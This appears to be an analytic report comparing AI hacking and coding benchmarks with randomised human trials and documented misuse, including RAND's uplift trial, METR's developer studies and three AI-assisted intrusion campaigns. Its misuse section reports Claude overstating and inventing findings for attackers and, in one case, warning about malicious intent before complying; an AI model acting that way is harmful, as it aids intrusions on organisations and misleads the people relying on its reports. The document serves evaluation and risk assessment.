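Most evidence about real software comes from people who found flaws. Few researchers publish searches that found nothing, so success looks more common than it is. This bias can carry over into tests. *HoF-Bench* (2026), for example, consists of published flaws that one company's AI systems had already discovered. Such a test can show whether another system finds the same flaws, but not how often AI finds flaws in general, because it includes only flaws that AI has found.

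When a developer announces that a model has made ten serious discoveries, their significance depends on how many programs the model searched. Finding ten in 20 programs would be much stronger evidence of a capable model than finding ten in 20,000, which could be luck. The CyberGym team's search is informative largely because the team reported how many projects it covered. GPT-5 found 22 flaws in 431 projects, or about one for every 20.

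The opposite complaint is that benchmarks make models look weaker than they are. ExploitGym provides some support for it:

- It allowed one attempt per task. Across all the models and the longer runs, at least one attempt succeeded on 239 tasks, compared with 157 for the best model in two hours.
- Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks after two hours, when the standard test stops.
- An attack counted only if it used the flaw that came with the task. Mythos Preview broke in on 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 210, but many of those attacks used some other flaw that the model had found for itself.

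The last rule makes sense for comparing models on the same problem, but a real attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked. The rule also widens Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5, from 8% by the number of successful break-ins to 31% by the official count.

David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that current tests measure only the most basic abilities and are very far from showing whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. His company sells AI attack testing, so he has a commercial interest in this claim. But *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), which describes an agent that dominated capture-the-flag hacking competitions that year, concedes that winning them doesn't guarantee real-world results.

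Both complaints can be right, because they apply to different claims. Unpublished failures distort estimates of how often a model succeeds, and so of how much harm it might do, but they have little bearing on whether it can succeed at all. A developer making an inability argument has to explain away every confirmed success, however many other searches failed. In assessing that argument, a few well-documented discoveries outweigh a low benchmark score.

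### FrontierCyber

A test on real systems that counted failures as well as successes would avoid much of the selection problem. Irregular released one in June 2026. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* sets out how it works:

1. Irregular chooses a real system, such as a phone, a database or a web service, and sets up a copy with its usual defences. It plants no flaws.
2. It fixes a goal, such as reading a private file, and hides a marker that the agent can obtain only by reaching that goal.
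3. It fixes the starting conditions, including the agent's access, tools, information and budget.
4. Before any model runs, it predicts how hard the challenge will be. The prediction draws on things like how much scrutiny the code has had, how strong the defences are and how many steps an attack would probably need. Each challenge goes into one of four bands, from easy to elite.
5. Models attempt the challenge with no hint about where to look. Markers along the way record partial progress, such as reaching information that should have been out of bounds.
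6. Experts review how far each model got and by what route, and Irregular compares this with the predicted difficulty.
7. Irregular saves the whole set of challenges, software versions and scoring rules as a dated snapshot.

Some challenges use older software with a known flaw, and Irregular labels these separately because they test exploitation without discovery.

The date on a snapshot matters because the difficulty of attacking a real system changes over time. Once somebody publishes a flaw, a model may be able to solve the challenge by recalling the flaw instead of discovering it. Irregular therefore says that a June run of one model and a September run of another are not comparable, even on the same snapshot. An evaluator who wants to know whether a new model is better has to rerun the old one at the same time. This makes FrontierCyber awkward for tracking progress over years, for which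 a fixed set of puzzles is more convenient.

In the first round, models fully reached some goals and made partial progress on others. They also found previously unknown flaws, and one model combined several on a phone to access private information. Irregular says that successive generations of models made measurable gains, but its introduction gives no scores for individual models, so readers can't tell whether those with higher CTF scores did better. A table listing each model's CTF score beside its score against real targets would be the most direct evidence yet on whether the first predicts the second.

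Low scores on FrontierCyber will be hard to interpret because nobody knows whether its unsolved challenges have solutions. By contrast, a person solved each of the Wiz challenges before any model tried, so a model that failed one had missed something. Irregular addresses this by judging models on the whole suite, where a few impossible challenges matter less. That works for comparing models, since they all face the same impossible challenges. It helps less with an inability argument, where the developer needs to know that the model failed because it lacked the ability rather than because the challenge had no solution.

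## A hacking trial with people, repeated in 2026 with AI agents

Most hacking tests run a model by itself, so they don't measure how much it would help a person with little training. AISI commissioned RAND to measure this in a randomised trial, which found little clear benefit from AI. RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents, which solved all of them.

### Eight hours with a chatbot

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the original trial. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles that RAND had arranged into three complete attacks. The puzzles covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Some participants were novices, and others had technical backgrounds, including some in security.

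Half the participants used AI models as chatbots, and half worked without AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had up to eight hours.

Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. AI raised the completion rate on the easiest attack by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. The uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant.

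An 18-point gain would matter if it were real, and a trial of this size could easily fail to confirm it. Suppose that half the participants were novices, with about 39 in each group. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the two groups could then be as wide as

1.96 × √(0.25/39 + 0.25/39) = 0.22,

or 22 percentage points. The evidence that novices gained more than technical participants is weaker still, because it depends on the difference between two uncertain estimates.

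Almost everyone failed the harder attacks, so completion rates couldn't show partial help, as with the core tasks in Active Site's laboratory trial. Progress within each attack was more informative. AI helped novices most with the first questions, an effect Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think the models gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, rather than an equal boost at every stage.

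*Script Kiddie Uplift* reports a smaller study that counted steps. ("Script kiddie" is slang for an attacker who relies on other people's programs.) In 101 attempts by 38 novices at eight hacking scenarios, those with AI-written code got 0.88 of a step further on average than those with only the internet (confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). Counting steps can therefore reveal help that completion rates miss, although an attacker who gets one step further may still be far from the goal.

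Among participants who finished a challenge in RAND's trial, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as those without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast. Neither difference was statistically significant. These comparisons leave out everyone who failed, so if AI enabled some weaker novices to finish, their slower times would make the speed-up look smaller than it was.

Safeguards also hindered the people using AI. Half of them had a request refused, and 40% of those (about one in five of the whole AI group) needed three or more follow-ups. These refusals are realistic for someone using an ordinary chatbot, but they make the trial weak evidence for an inability argument, which has to hold without safeguards.

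### The same challenges with an agent

For the retest, published in June 2026, RAND used Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running its models as agents. With Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, and the model fees for the whole set came to less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

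One agent used progress that a different model had left behind on the target system. This saved time and money, so the reported time and cost may be slightly too low. RAND also warns that an agent could similarly exploit a system whose owner had only partly cleaned up after an earlier attack.

The trial with people measured *chatbot uplift*, the difference between how well people do with a chatbot and how well they do without one. The 2026 study measured *agent performance*, how much of a task a model completes when it can carry out the steps itself. A model can have high agent performance and still produce little chatbot uplift if people ask it poor questions or can't carry out its suggestions.

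RAND concludes that these attacks are now within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code. If novices could run the agent as well as RAND's researchers did, their uplift on the harder attacks would be close to 100 percentage points, since almost nobody managed them without AI. But no novices took part in the retest, and the researchers who ran the agent knew what a finished attack looked like and could recognise a stalled process. RAND accepts that some people may find the software daunting but expects this barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can help them install it.

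IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes data from a large hacking competition with 1,078 teams, of which 120 used AI agents. Experienced teams gained considerably from the agents, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. Teams chose whether to use agents, so the comparison doesn't establish that agents made the weaker teams worse. It does suggest that some users struggle to get full performance from an agent.

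### Three changes at once

RAND's retest used newer models than its trial, ran them as agents, and no longer had people carry out the attacks. Each change could plausibly have made a large difference to the results.

Models improved quickly over this period. AISI measures the length of a hacking task by how long a human expert would need, and estimates the length that models can complete 80% of the time. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI found in February 2026 that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would have grown about threefold (2^(8/4.7) = 3.3) in the eight months between August 2025 and April 2026. AISI also tested models as agents on its simulated corporate network, giving each the same budget of 10 million tokens. The average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o, released in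 August 2024, to 9.8 with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

Turning a chatbot into an agent helps because the model can test its own ideas by running a command, reading the error and trying something else without waiting for anyone. The quality of the agent software also matters. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 ranked 15th of 18 models in one hacking test, but rivalled the leader once testers gave it better software.

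The effect of removing the person is harder to predict. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 people who had a chat assistant running Claude models during a 24-hour university competition. When the assistant suggested a command, the typical user returned with the output 23 seconds later, and users rejected fewer than 1% of the suggestions. Many did little more than slowly relay commands and output between the model and the computer.

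Participants also varied greatly in how well they used the assistant. Counting only tasks with a known outcome, people with more experience of using AI for security succeeded at 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for people with little experience. Tang and colleagues conclude that poor prompts and missing context often held teams back more than limits in the model's reasoning did.

By contrast, a skilled person can help an agent that is stuck. The developers of the best agent in that study had it retry five challenges it had failed, and with occasional human guidance it solved two. In one, it had used up its entire budget trying to open a graphical program on a machine with no display. A person told it to study the program's code instead.

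*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a student competition with 16 challenges. Teams that directed a model by hand solved 2.7 on average, teams with autonomous agents solved 5.5, and teams that combined the two solved 7.7. However, only two teams used agents alone and only three used the combination. Teams also chose their own methods, so the students able to build an agent may have been better hackers to begin with.

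### Why nobody can divide up the credit

RAND has results for people using older models as chatbots and for newer models working as agents. It has no results for other combinations, such as an older model working as an agent, so either the model or the software could account for most of the change.

Tang and colleagues came closer to separating the two by running four agent systems with three models on the same 17 new challenges. The table shows how many challenges each combination solved.

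| Agent software | Haiku 3.5 | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench agent | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Proprietary agent | 3 | 10 | 12 |

Moving from the Cybench agent with Haiku 3.5 to Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 raises the total from 1 to 11. The credit for those ten extra challenges depends on which change comes first:

- Changing the model first adds 2, and then changing the software adds 8.
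- Changing the software first adds 2, and then changing the model adds 8.

Good software and a strong model each helped little without the other. If the same was true of RAND's challenges, complete data would show how much the better model and the better software each added when combined with the other, but even that would not give a single percentage for the model's share of the improvement.

The table also suggests that the original trial's chatbot format may have understated what an attacker could already do in 2025. Opus 4.1, one of the models that RAND's participants used, solved 8 of the 17 challenges when it worked through Claude Code. Those were different challenges, so this doesn't show that it could have solved RAND's.

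### A design that could separate the changes

A better study would randomly assign novices to five groups, all with the same challenges and time limit:

1. no AI
2. an August 2025 model as a chatbot
3. the August 2025 model as an agent
4. an April 2026 model as a chatbot
5. the April 2026 model as an agent

Comparing the two chatbot groups would show how much the newer model helps people who do the work themselves, and comparing the two agent groups would show the same for people who delegate it. The researchers could also measure, for each model, the benefit of switching from a chatbot to an agent.

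To isolate the effect of the person, they would run both agents on the same challenges with a fixed prompt and no participant. If novices with an agent did worse than the agent alone, the novices would be holding it back.

Such a study might not need many people if the effects are as large as the retest implies. If the two conditions were equally good, a trial with ten people in each group would produce nine successes against one only about once in 1,000 trials. Detecting smaller differences would require much larger groups.

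RAND could usefully start by running the trial's original models in Claude Code on the original challenges, which would need no participants. If those models solved the harder attacks, the chatbot format would explain much of the trial's reassuring result. If they failed, the retest must have needed the newer models to succeed, at least in Claude Code.

This depends on the old models remaining available and unchanged. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift studies. One said that a model began refusing more requests while the team was preparing its experiment, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study. Comparing several generations of models would require developers to keep those versions available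 for years.

### A reassuring answer that lasted eight months

RAND's trial is an *anchor study*, an expensive and relatively realistic study that evaluators can use to interpret cheaper tests. It randomly assigned participants of different skill levels. Its main result was reassuring, particularly for the harder attacks. But it used models from August 2025, and by April 2026 agents could solve every challenge. The reassurance was therefore already out of date when Aguirre and colleagues published their results on 28 May.

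The trial's result may still fairly describe what people could do with 2025 chatbots, but it would be a mistake to use it as evidence about newer models or agents. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that studies often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they might use it a few years after a model's release. A release decision depends heavily on that later use, because attackers will keep learning and building better tools.

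Repeating a human trial for every new model is rarely practical, since each repeat needs new participants. But the retest shows that evaluators can check at low cost whether a trial's conclusion still holds. They could keep the challenges private and run new agents on them every few months. Once agents solve tasks that people with chatbots could not, the old trial is no longer evidence that those tasks are out of reach.

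The main objection to both studies is that nobody defended the target, so neither can fully stand in for a real attack. This weakens the 2026 retest more than the trial with people, because people who can't complete an attack on an undefended system probably couldn't complete one on a defended system.

RAND largely accepts the objection. It limits its strongest warning to unpatched systems, many of which it thinks novices could exploit now or very soon. It also notes that tests of attack alone don't measure how AI helps defenders. It proposes adding active defenders who can detect and counter attacks, because the simpler test settings are now too easy for models. These tests would be more complex and expensive, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill.

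## Coding benchmarks compared with developer trials and code review

Ordinary programming is harmless, but AI developers monitor their models' coding ability because it might help speed up AI research. Their safety frameworks set thresholds for models that could do this to a great extent. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* explains that this matters because some economic models predict that automating AI research could compress many years of progress into months, with enormous effects on national security. Much of AI research is writing code, so evaluators use coding tests as a proxy for the ability to speed it up.

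The results inform judgements about risk. Before Anthropic deployed Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check. METR based this judgement mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic. It still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

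### The time horizon

METR's best-known coding measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. The length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, calculate it in four steps:

1. They assemble 170 automatically scored tasks, which take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours.
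2. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimate the length themselves.
3. Each model attempts each task about eight times.
4. The researchers fit a curve for each model, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

The curve is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon.

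OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If o3's was five times shorter, k is about 0.86 and the curve gives:

- a 22-minute task: 80%
- a 110-minute task: 50%
- a 550-minute task: 20%

A model with a two-hour horizon fails many shorter tasks and completes some much longer ones. Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) cites a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

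The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

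The horizon also depends on who is timed on the tasks. Kwa and colleagues tried some of METR's own coding tasks and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor 110 minutes would take a maintainer 6 to 22 minutes, so a model with a long horizon may save little time for someone who already knows the code.

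### Experienced developers, with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR that directly tested whether AI saves developers time. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large, well-known software projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features. The tasks took two hours on average, and the researchers randomly chose whether the developer could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI.

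The outcome was the percentage change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

AI increased task completion time by an estimated 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. At 19%, a task that took two hours without AI would take about 2 hours 23 minutes with it.

Few people expected this result. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast cuts of 39% and 38%. Benchmark results were also misleading. The best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 past problems from open-source projects. An earlier experiment cited by Becker and colleagues found that AI cut the time needed to write a basic web server by 56%, but few programmers work mainly on tasks that simple and self-contained.

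Becker and colleagues studied only sixteen developers on mature projects, and they do not claim that AI slows down programmers in general. The developers' mistaken belief may matter more widely, because it is tempting to use surveys instead of trials. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median speed-up of threefold and a gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

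### Why the trial could not simply be repeated

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. They worked on more than 800 tasks with newer tools. METR (2026) published these estimates in February:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
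| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks the new figures probably understate the benefit. By then, many developers were unwilling to do half of their work without AI, and those who expected the most from AI were the most likely to decline to take part. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

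Suppose AI halves the time for 40% of a developer's work and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20%, but if the developer withholds that 40% from the trial, the results will show no saving.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) provides some evidence that developers can roughly predict where AI will help. The speed-up was 6% across the whole trial but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers can make this prediction, the tasks they withheld from the trial were probably the ones where AI would have helped most.

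Other problems made the data harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged people from taking part. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once often worked on something else while they waited, so they struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

METR's latest design avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make the same program for fine-tuning a model run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast.

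The pilot shows that a newer model can make a large difference to people who already have a good one, but it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. It is also less realistic than the first trial, in which developers brought their own work. The pilot's task, making a program run faster, has an unusually clear measure of success, so the pilot resembles a coding benchmark more than the first trial did.

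### From passing tests to merging code

Faster coding is only useful if the code is good enough to keep. Coding benchmarks usually measure this with automated tests of whether a program behaves as required. In a real project, a maintainer reads the proposed change (a pull request) and decides whether to merge it into the main code, weighing its readability, its fit with the project's conventions and its effects on other code, as well as whether it works.

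METR first compared automated tests with its own staff's reviews of one model's work on 18 difficult tasks. In a later, larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they did not know which changes were written by humans and which by models.

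The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human changes, so some rejections reflect strictness or differences of opinion. METR therefore divides the models' merge rates by 0.68. Averaged over the five models, the figures work out roughly as follows:

- attempts: 95 problems × 5 models = 475
- passed the automated tests: 265 / 475 = 56%
- would be merged: 56% − 35 points = 21%
- adjusted for strict reviewers: 21% / 0.68 = 31%

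Maintainers accepted barely a fifth of the attempts as submitted, so a developer would be wrong to read the 56% as the share of problems solved. METR puts the gap after adjustment at 24 points.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers accept a good change 68% of the time and never accept a bad one. If they sometimes accept a bad one, the true share of good changes is below 31%. The unadjusted 21% is the better guide for a project that wants to merge AI code without further work, while the adjusted figure is fairer for comparing models with people. Even that comparison is uneven, because the people had revised their work after receiving comments, while the models had one attempt. But METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

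Automated tests can also reject good code. OpenAI points out that programmers write tests to check a particular change, so the tests can be too strict for a different but valid solution. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at failed attempts on 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

Higher benchmark scores did not always mean more usable code. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of 95 problems, up from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the share that maintainers would merge hardly changed. Many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now passed them but failed on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only three more problems than Opus 4, but its code was clearly better. GPT-5 passed almost as many as Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality was substantially worse. The score was a reasonable guide to large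 differences between models but a poor guide to small ones.

METR also found that merge rates were improving about ten percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference largely disappears in an analysis of only the models that were the best when they came out.

### Which explanations still hold

One explanation for the gap between benchmarks and real work is that benchmark tasks come with a clear goal and an automatic check. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, although they were improving at a similar rate on both.

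This explanation has held up best. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements and added more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

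The research group Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. Kelly Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models scored 65% when judged by the standards for human staff. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither model met those standards in a later round, although the two lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

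Models are improving quickly on messy work too. Human Progress reports results from the Remote Labor Index, in which people compare an AI system's finished project with a paid professional's. When the index launched, the best system matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects, and Fable 5 does so on 16.1%.

Familiarity with the code probably explains part of the original slowdown. The developers in the 2025 trial had each made about 1,500 changes to their projects, so they had a great deal of knowledge that the models lacked and needed less help. But the developers who returned for the second trial were also working on their existing projects, and the estimated effect of AI on their work changed from a slowdown to a speedup. This is at most weak evidence that knowing a codebase well is no longer enough to make AI a hindrance, because only ten developers returned and the interval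 around the estimate includes zero.

A third possibility is that developers hadn't yet learned to use the tools. In the 2025 trial, 93% had used chatbots but only 44% had used Cursor. This explanation has weakened most. Many developers now refuse to work without AI, so inexperience is no longer a plausible reason for a large gap. Their enthusiasm doesn't prove that they are faster, since the developers in the 2025 trial also felt faster while working more slowly.

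It is harder to tell whether current models meet the quality standards that automated tests don't measure, because the newest model in the merge study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. METR expects that better prompts and a chance to act on feedback would fix many of the problems its maintainers found. Newer models may well have closed much of the gap, but automated tests would not show this because a clean solution and a messy one would both pass.

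The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor estimate of how current tools affect the same kind of developer. In its February 2026 progress report, METR concluded that newer models speed developers up materially, though it could not say by how much.

### Why software has more anchor studies than biology

Researchers can check coding scores against real work far more easily than biology scores, because programming is legal, common and cheap to observe. The developers in Becker and colleagues' trial spent about 490 hours on their tasks, or roughly $74,000 at $150 an hour, and were doing work that their projects needed anyway. The biology laboratory trial with novices scheduled up to 156 hours for each of 153 people, for a maximum of nearly 24,000 hours.

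Software trials also yield more information per participant. A developer can do some tasks with AI and others without it, so researchers can compare the same person's work both ways. They can't do this with a novice learning to grow cells, because someone who has learned the skill with AI can't learn it again without AI.

Some studies need no participants. Epoch AI examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each merged change unaided. By these estimates, a contributor's output on a small but growing share of working days would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. METR has tried a related method on 5,305 transcripts of its own technical staff using Claude Code.

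This evidence takes little effort to collect but is easy to misread. AI can produce longer code without adding functionality, and people with AI often take on work they would otherwise have skipped. METR therefore distinguishes uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in value. For example, someone who uses AI to build ten unneeded tools has a large uplift on new tasks but almost none in value.

### From faster coding to faster AI research

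Even a well-measured coding speed-up is only a proxy for faster research, because researchers also choose experiments, interpret results and wait for computers. In a July 2026 note, METR (2026) uses a standard economic formula to convert one into the other:

U = [c × g^(s−1) + (1 − c)]^(1/(s−1))

Here U is the researcher's overall uplift, c is the share of time spent coding before AI, and g is the coding speed-up. The term s describes how easily extra code can substitute for other work. If s is 0, research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions.

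Take a researcher who spends half the time coding and becomes three times as fast at it:

- if s = 0, U = 1 / (0.5/3 + 0.5) = 1.5
- if s = 2, U = 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2

With s = 0, U could not exceed 2 even if coding were instant, but with s = 2 it has no upper limit. Nobody knows the right value of s for AI research, so METR tries a range.

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes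 other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

Most open-source projects publish their code, but the work here is largely hard to observe because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The assessment also measures progress mainly through benchmarks with clear answers, so it can't fully serve as an independent check on them. If AI is speeding up coding much more than the choice of research directions, a doubling on those benchmarks could overstate how much research as a whole has sped up.

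## Pre-release test results compared with misuse seen after release

Real misuse is the evidence closest to the harm that evaluators want to predict, but it is also the hardest to interpret because nobody designs it as an experiment. The public learns about it from victims, security companies and AI developers, who decide what to look for and what to publish. Most of the detailed cases involve hacking, and three campaigns are documented well enough to attempt a comparison with test scores.

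### Espionage through Claude Code

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a hacking campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into "a handful" of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the practical work of the attacks. People chose the targets, approved the start of each attack and decided which data to take.

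Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have login details that did not work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its results. Hacking puzzles hardly measure this fault, because a scoring program immediately rejects false answers without penalizing the agent, and real attackers have no such program.

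Outsiders can't tell which system card's hacking results to compare with these attacks, because Anthropic named the product but not the model version. Claude Opus 4.1, which was available at the time, later solved 8 of 17 new puzzles through Claude Code in the study by Tang and colleagues. A handful of successes against 30 organisations is compatible with that score, but also with a much higher or lower one.

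Many security specialists found the evidence thin. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who objected that Anthropic gave defenders no indicators of compromise, traces such as the addresses of an attacker's computers. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other organisations could have used such indicators to check whether the same group had attacked them. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that several experts questioned how autonomous the attacks had been, and that one called the announcement a marketing stunt.

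Claude did 80-90% of the work in the campaign, and some of what it gave the attackers was nonsense. Another sceptic, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, misread that figure as a success rate and asked why models give attackers what they want 90% of the time when everyone else gets flattery, refusals and nonsense.

The complaint about missing evidence is harder to answer. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told CyberScoop that he could not disclose all the evidence that pointed the company to China. SC Media added that victims and governments often need time to investigate before they can confirm anything. Anthropic has since published indicators for several other campaigns, and outside companies have found attacks run largely by AI, so the general claim is now easier to believe.

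The 80% to 90% figure still depends on Anthropic's reading of its own logs and on what one counts. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for up to four hours and a person for up to ten minutes. At those maximums, the person accounted for about 4% of the time (10 of 250 minutes), but it was the person who decided to attack.

### Nine Mexican agencies

Gambit Security reported that a small group used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. According to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, the group took 195 million identity and tax records.

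Gambit recovered many of the attackers' prompts, so its account is unusually detailed. The figures in VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* include:

- 1,088 prompts
- 5,317 commands that AI carried out, or about five per prompt
- about 75% of all remote commands run by Claude
- 305 internal servers analysed with OpenAI's models

Thomson Reuters quoted Gambit as calling it a "hybrid, human-directed operation". Claims Journal (2026) reported that Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent and later complied. VPN Central's figures do not include the number of commands that failed.

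The Claude version has no score here either, but GPT-4.1 reproduced only 9.4% of the flaws in CyberGym, the test built from published software flaws. That low score did little to predict this misuse, because CyberGym doesn't test whether a model can make sense of data from hundreds of servers, which a model that is poor at breaking in may still do for people who already have access.

Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute, two of the reported victims, both dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. The security firm CovertSwarm criticised Gambit's first report for not clearly separating the plans Claude wrote from those the attackers carried out, though it accepted the stolen data as evidence that some had worked. Gambit later counted the commands that were executed, which partly addresses this criticism. The denials are harder to assess because agencies have reasons to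 play down a breach and security companies have reasons to publicise one.

### A hundred companies for $5,000

The third campaign has both a count of the sites attacked and an estimate of what the attacks cost. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) describes more than 20 control panels for AI hacking agents that their probably malicious owners had left open to the internet, so a researcher could watch the agents at work. *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports on the busiest user, a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at more than 100 companies. The hacker wrote fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions, and the agents did almost everything else.

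The estimated model cost was $5,000, which gives:

- success rate: 100 / 1,200 = about 8%
- cost per site attempted: $5,000 / 1,200 = about $4
- cost per success: $5,000 / 100 = $50

The 8% is approximate. It could be too low if some attacks were unfinished when the count was made public, or too high if the agents exaggerated their successes, as Claude had in 2025. Several companies confirmed an incident, but one said the site held only product support information. Reuters, whose story Claims Journal carried, could not establish how much data the hacker took overall.

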